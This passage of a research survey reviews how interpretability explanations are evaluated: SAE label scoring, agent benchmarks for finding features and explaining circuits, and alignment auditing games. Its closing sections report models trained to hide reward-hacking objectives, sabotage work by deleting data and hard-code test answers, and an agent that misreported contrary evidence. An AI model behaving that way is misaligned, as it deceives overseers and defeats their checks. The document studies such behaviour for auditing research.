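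Another feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. This time the strongest excerpts led to the better label, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Excerpts from the whole range led to a label about words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession or quantity, which describes almost any English sentence. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, where guessing scores about 0.50.

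These scores are accuracies on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The counts below are invented to show how each fault could produce the detection score above.

| Label | Active excerpts accepted | Inactive excerpts accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow (buffers) | 50 of 100 | 2 of 100 | (50 + 98)/200 = 74% |
| Too broad (grammar) | 90 of 100 | 82 of 100 | (90 + 18)/200 = 54% |

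Labels based on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, because the labels missed weaker activations.

Testing labels on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also makes the labels look better than they are, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and a scoring model using its label marks 95% of active texts and 5% of inactive ones as active. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 95%. But in a million ordinary texts, the model would mark 950 active texts and 49,950 inactive ones as active, so fewer than 2% of the texts it marked would activate the feature.

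### What the labeller has to know

A program can collect the excerpts without understanding them, but the labeller must recognise Latin to name a feature "Latin". To test the label, it must also distinguish continuous Latin text from Roman names and isolated mottos.

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench needed this kind of knowledge to choose their test texts. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats. One candidate had an activation of 33 on a sentence about a pet cat. The agent then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

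For tax filing, the same agent compared two candidate features on a text about Form 4868, which Americans use to get more time to file their income tax returns. One had an activation of 47. The other, feature 18,713, is the benchmark's own reference for tax filing, and it had an activation of 0.9. Only someone who knows what the form is for can see that feature 18,713 has missed part of the concept.

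### Good labels for random networks

Since a label can predict activations well, it is tempting to treat a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random ones:

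- models with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- models with the same replacement everywhere except in the weights that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers
- models as they were before any training.

They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Scores dropped to about chance when the researchers gave a trained model new random numbers for every token, including repeats of the same word, so the test could still detect failure.

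Many features of the random models respond to a single token. A random network still treats "papers" in much the same way wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for "papers", and a label that mentions the word will predict it well. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. If all of it falls on "papers", the entropy is 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but in random models it didn't. Only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with well-predicted activations.

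Some labels also made random features sound more abstract than they were. The texts that activated one feature most strongly had only "Stark" in common, as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its label described people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

Heap and colleagues argue that an average label score can't show whether an SAE has found anything that training put in the model, so researchers should compare the score with that of a random model. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of this kind. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar problem by randomising the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with some parts frozen at random values got interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. A completely untrained SAE is easier to tell from a trained one. The untrained SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested had a median detection score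 of 0.54, against 0.74 for a trained one.

### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate without identifying its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Their notes show that these features differ, since some are active mainly in algebra or scientific writing and others in several languages. On average, knowing a feature's label still leaves about 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it is, roughly the same as choosing among seven equally likely features.

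Detection scores can't reveal this because they test each feature separately. If "plural nouns" predicts all 101 features well, all 101 get a high score. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours. The scoring model receives one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only the neighbour, and has to use the label to pick the one that activates the feature. A label that fits both texts equally well scores about 0.5.

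This collection probably exaggerates the problem, because so many of its features concern singular and plural words. Some also come from different layers of the same model and may carry much the same information. McCann hasn't yet run the proposed score on machine-written labels. But the objection matters for any claim that a model "uses its plural-noun feature", because the model may have dozens of such features.

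### What the feature does to the output

All these tests concern when a feature is active. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour need to know what happens when they add the feature's direction to the activations, and this effect can be quite different from what the feature is active on. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

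In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature two scores. The input score is high if the tokens that activate a feature are also the ones its direction most promotes. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the promoted tokens become. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 responds reliably to the word "primary", but moderate steering with it had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it turned "She saw a" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

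Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, over SAE results that others had published. The gain over their own unfiltered features was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the features whose activations best track a behaviour aren't the best for producing it.

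One remedy is to label a feature by its effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues either calculated which tokens the feature's direction promotes or amplified the feature and recorded which tokens' logits changed most, then had a language model describe those tokens. To test the labels, they steered a model with the feature and with two random ones, and asked an LLM judge which of the three sets of outputs matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. On one group of SAE features, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% with the two kinds of output-based label.

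The usual labels predicted activations better than output-based labels did, and combining the two generally worked best on both tests. The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output-based label was more general or described a different aspect of the feature.

### SAEScientist-Bench

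SAEScientist-Bench, which appeared in September 2026, reverses the labelling task, so that agents start with a concept and look for a feature. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on features of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, three of which appeared at two layers. The concepts included seven languages or animals, such as Turkish and cats, and kinds of text such as job postings, weather forecasts and drug dosing instructions.

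An agent can revise its test texts as often as it likes before it submits one feature. Each agent attempted every task three times. For each submission, a program measured activations on eight texts that express the concept, eight near misses (such as English text about Portuguese) and four unrelated texts. It then calculated three scores:

$$\text{Rank}=100\times\frac{2r_{\text{ref}}}{r+r_{\text{ref}}},\qquad \text{Selectivity}=100\times\max(0,\,2A-1),$$

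$$\text{Steering}=100\times\max\!\left(0,\,\frac{T-T_{\text{control}}}{4}\right).$$

$r$ is the feature's average position when the program sorts the whole dictionary by activation on the concept texts, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the position of a reference feature that experts chose. $A$ is the probability that a concept text activates the feature more strongly than one of the other texts does. $T$ is an average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the steered model's answers express the concept. $T_{\text{control}}$ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with steering in a random direction.

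For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature with an average position of about 643, compared with 13 for the reference feature, which gave it a rank score of $100\times26/656$, or about 4. But the chosen feature separated the two groups of texts perfectly, for a selectivity of 100, and its steering score was 88.8, higher than the reference's 85.0. The average of the three scores, 64.2, doesn't show how much they differed.

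| Agent | Overall | Rank (computed) | Selectivity (computed) | Steering (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
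| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

Kimi K3's selectivity of 92.9 means that the feature it chose activated more on a concept text than on another text about 96% of the time. Grok 4.6's steering score of 31.5 is a gain of about 1.3 points on the four-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the reference features. The agents could measure activations during the search but could not test steering, so they chose features using the kind of evidence that Arad and colleagues found unreliable for choosing features to steer with.

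Some of the failures came from agents ignoring their own measurements. In one Portuguese run, Claude Opus 5 chose a feature with an activation of 3.8 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on its English translation. Steering with that feature had no effect. GLM-5.2 picked a feature for clinical symptoms even though the feature had an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The agent dismissed this activation as negligible in its report.

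Rank and selectivity can be calculated once someone has chosen the texts. The steering score depends on GPT-4o, which rated the steered answer and two controls, unlabeled and in shuffled order. A simple program could check whether an answer is in Portuguese, but deciding whether it contains "practical gardening advice" requires a judge with knowledge of gardening. The steering score also doesn't measure damage to the answer. For property listings, three of the agents mostly chose the same feature. Steering with it raised the concept rating far more than the reference did (90 against 39 on the 100-point scale) but left 32.5% of the answers broken or badly repetitive.

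The expert reference isn't ground truth either. Its rank score is 100 by definition, and Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts to help choose the reference features, so part of the gap between 65.8 and 85.6 comes from how the reference was scored and chosen. The reference feature for Portuguese got a perfect selectivity score, but in GPT-5.6 Sol's test the feature activated more strongly on an English passage about the Portuguese language (34) than on a passage written in Portuguese (21).

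### Is it the model's own concept?

Researchers can check whether a label predicts which new texts activate the feature and how steering with the feature changes the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues count correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence for a label. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests on near misses and counterexamples, and for a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A language model can run most of these tests if people check a sample of its judgements.

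Neither test shows that the model uses the human concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for steering even if we are wrong about what it does in the unmodified model. The reference feature for Portuguese might represent text in Portuguese, anything to do with the language, or something that has no short name in English. Sol's English passage is evidence against the first possibility but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Existing human labels can't settle the question, since Haklay and colleagues found that some published labels were unreliable on new text. Further tests can rule out only the alternatives that someone has proposed, and a labeller that works in human language will mostly propose human concepts.

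## Agents that explain circuits through their own experiments

A labeller that sees only a fixed set of excerpts can't rule out a wrong explanation that fits all of them. An agent can choose new inputs, measure the response and revise its description. This is especially useful for circuits, because automatic search produces a list of heads and MLPs without explaining what any of them does.

### FIND and MAIA

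Researchers at MIT built the first agents of this kind. Nobody has correct descriptions of the units in real networks to check an agent's descriptions against (Gordon, 2024, *AI agents help explain other AI systems*), so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023, *FIND*) wrote more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some do arithmetic, some edit strings of letters, and some imitate parts of a language model. For example, one returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The agent can't see a function's code, but it can run the function on any input it chooses.

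One function scores words by how closely they relate to road transport. An agent built on GPT-4 investigated it in four rounds:

| Round | Some of the words tested | Agent's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98; cat, tree and house about 0 | More words needed |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41; airplane and happiness about 0 | Something to do with transport |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13; boat and walking about 0 | Ground vehicles |
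| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54; helicopter about 0 | Ground vehicles |

The answer is nearly right, but a train, which is also a ground vehicle, had scored only 0.13. The agent did worse on a numeric function that falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rises from about 3 to 8. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and reported that the drop was between −6 and 0, although it had measured 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7.

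The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Part of the problem was that it started with ordinary words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Giving it ten words to start with, two of them relevant, raised its success on functions of this kind from 56% to 89%. But GPT-4 also reached 89% when it saw only the ten words and ran no experiments. Experiments helped more with factual relations such as countries and capitals, where it succeeded 92% of the time with experiments and 74% without.

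*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) extended the idea to image models. Its agent, MAIA, can find the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images and edit existing ones. If a neuron responds to a photo of a child in a bow tie, MAIA can put the bow tie on a pet, or replace it with a plain shirt, and measure the neuron's response again. The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, such as one that responds to a dog only if there is a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to those of human experts 53% of the time. MAIA still needed supervision, because it sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first idea, drew conclusions from too few images, or used an editing tool that changed the wrong thing.

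These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind them are long out of date, but later work has built on the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted MAIA's tools for a newer model, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts.

### An agent for published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on circuits in language models. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts, and asked it to explain each component separately. The agent could run activation patching, check where an attention head attends, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token probabilities to show which tokens it promotes.

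One of the heads was a Name Mover from the IOI circuit, head 9 in layer 9. A typical round went as follows:

1. The agent read the first results. At the end of each sentence, the head gave over 80% of its attention to the person who wasn't giving anything, and its output strongly promoted that person's name.
2. It proposed five explanations. For instance, the head might look for the recipient of a gift, for whoever isn't acting, or simply for a name near the start.
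3. It designed experiments to distinguish them. It replaced "gave" with other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head's output.

The agent eventually concluded that the head identifies a human recipient by attending to the person who isn't acting, which is close to the published description. But because patching didn't transfer specific names, the agent also reported that the head carries information about structure and not about which person is meant. That claim is hard to reconcile with the published account, in which the head copies the name, or with the agent's own finding that the head promotes the name.

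The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component across six published tasks. The smallest task, completing acronyms, involved 8 heads, and the largest, tracking which object is in which box, involved 64. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to the closest one in the original paper. The agent agreed with the experts fairly well, though seldom perfectly.

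Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in one pass. Claude's one-pass explanations scored about as well as the agent's. The agent's experiments may still have been worthwhile, since they tested whether an explanation held for new sentences. The score didn't reflect that testing because it compared only final answers.

### Why agreement with the experts proves little

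When the researchers asked about the IOI circuit without providing tools or results, Claude listed from memory every published head in at least five of the six groups and added two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall much of the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. It also didn't reproduce the published answers perfectly, so an imperfect score isn't evidence that a model is working without memory.

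A model can also guess how a circuit works. Claude said it didn't know the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it outlined a plausible one: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box in question and retrieve the object. This was broadly what the original researchers had found. There are few sensible ways to do such a task, so a model can get the general idea right without examining any attention heads.

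The experts' answers were sometimes doubtful too. The "previous-token" head that didn't fit its label on most texts came from an IOI circuit in a small Pythia model. The agent's experiments hadn't consistently shown the expected pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on ordinary text. A system that repeated the published label would have scored higher than one that noticed the problem.

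The box-tracking circuit has more doubtful labels. It includes 40 heads labelled "value fetchers", which are said to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest attention more than half the time. One head did so only 17% of the time, and 66% of the time its output most strongly promoted a wrong object from the prompt. The heads may still retrieve the right object collectively, but the label describes many of them poorly.

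### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the IOI experiments before Claude saw them:

$$\text{result shown}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{scrambled result}.$$

For the logit lens, scrambling means randomly reassigning the probabilities among the tokens. If Claude were relying only on memory, its explanations should be equally good at every value of $\alpha$.

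Accuracy fell sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, for both the agent and the single-pass prompt, so memory alone can't explain their performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. If the real result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, then at $\alpha=0.5$ Claude sees about 0.45 for "Mary" and 0.45 for some random token. Claude can easily tell which one is real, because only "Mary" appears in the sentence. It may therefore have recovered the true result from the noise or relied on memory.

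The test also can't rule out a mixture of the two. A model might need real evidence to recognise a Name Mover but look for one only because the paper was in its training data.

### Swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchanged the weights for attending (query and key) separately from those for copying (value and output). The distance between two heads is

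$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{attend}}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{copy}}}\right),$$

where JSD, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, measures how much each exchange changes the model's predictions.

They used these distances to score how the agent had grouped the heads. Let $a$ be a head's average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. If $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$, the score is 0.33. A head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The table gives the average score over all heads, with the best run in brackets.

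| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems scored higher than random groups on every task, but their average scores were generally below the experts'. Their best runs sometimes beat the experts, though that comparison favours the systems because they had 15 attempts at each task. Groupings that agreed more with the experts' tended to score higher. The rank correlation between agreement and score was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other tasks, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia.

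The check is useful for choosing among several runs of an agent, and memorised terminology can't improve the score. But it evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the Name Movers correctly but called them punctuation detectors would get the same score as one that labelled them correctly. It could also penalise a correct group, because two heads might do the same job but read their inputs from different directions in the residual stream, and swapping their weights would then disrupt both. Haklay and colleagues present the check as a proof of concept.

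### Circuits built from known programs

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took 84 small transformers from InterpBench, each trained to follow a known program, and left out the two that perform IOI. They traced each circuit component back to the program and wrote down its role. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 163 components with five kinds of role.

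| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | 15 MLPs |
| Mapper | Transforms the value at one position | 72 MLPs |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 MLPs |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 heads |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 heads |

The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in total. It chooses a tag only after it has studied every component, so the list of tags can't influence its hypotheses. Finally, it describes the task the whole circuit performs.

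One of the transformers, like the one Miller and colleagues studied, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. Given "c, x, a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first layer's MLP produced very different outputs for x and for other tokens (a distance of about 2.65), but nearly identical outputs among the other tokens (distances of 0.04 to 0.07). HyVE proposed that the MLP detects x's and tested this by patching the MLP's output for another token into the position of an x. The model then behaved almost exactly as if the x were gone (97% of the full effect), and the reverse patch produced 99% of the full effect. HyVE chose the correct tag, "indicator".

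A head in the second layer then averages these signals by attending equally to all positions. One agent correctly described the head as computing the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x's. The head needs equal weights to compute the fraction correctly. For "c, x, a" the signals are 0, 1 and 0, so weights of 1/3 each give the correct answer of 1/3, whereas weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would give 0.6.

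Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Correct tags | Quality of role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent could get 64% of the tags right without any experiments by calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, which would be correct for 104 of the 163 components. Qwen's 67% is barely better, so the tag scores are less impressive than they look. The ratings of the role descriptions are more informative. Two LLM judges rated each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower rating counted. The best average was only 0.59.

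The task descriptions have a different weakness, because agents can often work out the task from the five input-output examples they receive. HyVE's instructions even tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, without imposing HyVE's steps. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the model.

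### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' initial hypotheses were rarely the problem. For 17 components, Khan and colleagues checked by hand whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. The observations fully supported 94% of hypotheses with the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, but only 41% with Qwen, because it often added details it hadn't observed.

The agents also failed when they tried to test their hypotheses. Some agents planned experiments that couldn't show whether their hypotheses were right. For example, one agent planned to test its account of the averaging head by ablating the head and checking whether the output changed. That would show whether the head matters, but not whether it attends to all positions equally or mainly to the x's.

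Even good plans often failed because their code didn't run. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, rated 1.71 out of 2 on average, but nearly half of its code produced errors. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans averaged only 1.24. Many errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays with the wrong dimensions or forgetting the extra token at the start of each sequence. When no hypothesis passed within three attempts, HyVE kept the last one as a tentative answer.

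Testing did improve the final answers. When the researchers removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but they will still have to choose experiments that distinguish one explanation from another.

### Adding three numbers in Llama

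The benchmark's circuits average only two components, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a larger circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. This circuit completes sums of the form "A+B+C=". Earlier research had identified the circuit but not the role of every component, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components by hand, using ablation and patching on 99 sums that the model gets right.

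Some roles were clear. One head gives the first number 98% of its attention, and ablating it lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%. The third number was more difficult because three heads can carry it:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Main head | 75% |
| Main head and first backup | 41% |
| Main head and both backups | 12% |

HyVE with Claude first proposed that one head, the second backup, was a main carrier of the third number. It rejected this idea after ablating the head and seeing no drop in accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by ablating it together with the other two heads.

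Khan and colleagues deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. The last layer's MLP, for instance, promotes the right answer strongly according to the logit lens, but ablating it leaves accuracy at 99%. Three people rated the agents' descriptions of all ten components:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
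| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often mistook a signal that merely accompanies the answer for a cause of it. Gemini had written the best explanations on the benchmark, so success on small circuits with known programs may not carry over to ordinary models. But this result comes from one circuit with ten components, too few to rank the models reliably.

### What a known answer makes checkable

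When researchers know the program behind a circuit, a computer can check an agent's tags automatically. Role descriptions still need a judge, but the judge only has to compare two short texts. LLM judges mostly agreed with people on these comparisons (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Knowing the program helps little in deciding whether an experiment tests a hypothesis. Two human raters agreed well about role descriptions (0.80 on the larger set they rated), but only moderately about the agents' plans (0.46). Khan and colleagues therefore left plan quality out of the benchmark's official scores, although poor plans were one of the main reasons the agents failed.

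In an ordinary model, researchers also have no independent answer to check an explanation against. The reference roles for Llama came from the same kinds of intervention that HyVE uses, so people and agents could make the same mistake. For example, anyone who ablated heads only one at a time would have missed both backups for the third number.

Anyone can still check an agent's specific predictions. If an agent claims that a head is a backup, for example, they can ablate the main heads first and see whether accuracy then depends on the backup head. If it does, the result supports the claim for sums of three numbers, but it doesn't show what the head does when Llama processes other text.

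## Judging whether an explanation captures a model's goals

An explanation of how Llama adds three numbers covers one narrow behaviour, and anyone can test it on more sums. A goal is supposed to explain what a model does in many situations, including some that nobody has tried. Safety researchers care about goals because two models could behave identically in every test and still act differently once people rely on them. This also makes claims about goals the hardest interpretability results to check.

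Several goals usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose a model praises a weak essay. It may be aiming for the user's approval, or for a high mark from whatever system scores its answers. It may also mistakenly think the essay is good, or have a habit of praise that serves no goal. Collecting more examples of this praise won't distinguish between these explanations.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the general problem in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can often work out the third. Dogs want food, so a dog that heads for the kitchen when its owner leaves probably believes there is food there. With a language model, researchers see the actions but are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires. The paper adds that several combinations of beliefs and desires may predict the same behaviour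 in every situation we care about. If so, there may be no fact about which combination the model has.

### Auditing games

Researchers can't check an explanation of an ordinary model's goals against a known answer, so they build models whose goals they know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) proposed such games. Its model had a reward-hacking objective, meaning it tried to get high scores in ways its designers hadn't intended, and extra training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

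People can play a game like this only once because afterwards they know the answer, but agents can start afresh every time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) gave the same model to an agent that could talk to it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it.

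A single agent won the game 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. But Bricken and colleagues had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other looked for anything concerning in hundreds of conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

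### What interpretability tools added

AuditBench, from February 2026, has many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. These combinations give $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

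The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the frontier. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (conversation only) | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
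| Many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers begun for the target, which it has to finish | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the target's internals, and a second language model generated their varied inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, these tools did no better than conversation.

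The five interpretability tools included SAEs, steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, their effect depended on how the target had been trained:

| Target learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
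| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

A tool can lower success because the agent has a limited budget and may use it on false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Agents also failed to use good evidence. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating.

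In other cases the tools clearly helped. Conversation alone exposed a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. An SAE raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, though two of the tools that don't look inside the model reached 15.

These results seem to conflict with those of Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability was key. The two studies used different targets, agents and tools, so they don't show which result is typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a newer tool, which describes a model's activations in writing, on the original hidden-objective model. Agents given these descriptions found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools did, and could succeed without seeing the data that had produced the objective.

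The scoring is generous. An agent can make nine wrong guesses without losing marks, and every target has something to find, so an agent that sees problems everywhere isn't penalised. An agent can also get full marks for describing what a model does without saying why. Several of the 14 behaviours, such as getting more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are hardly goals.

### Finding saboteurs among harmless models

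In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which some models were harmless. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed in two without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and a summary report for each model. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

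The researcher got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it combined them. In an invented example, if 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04, almost the same as 2. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The averages weren't enough because the two harmless models were unusually erratic. The averages would have been enough if those models had behaved as well as the public version of Sonnet 4.5.

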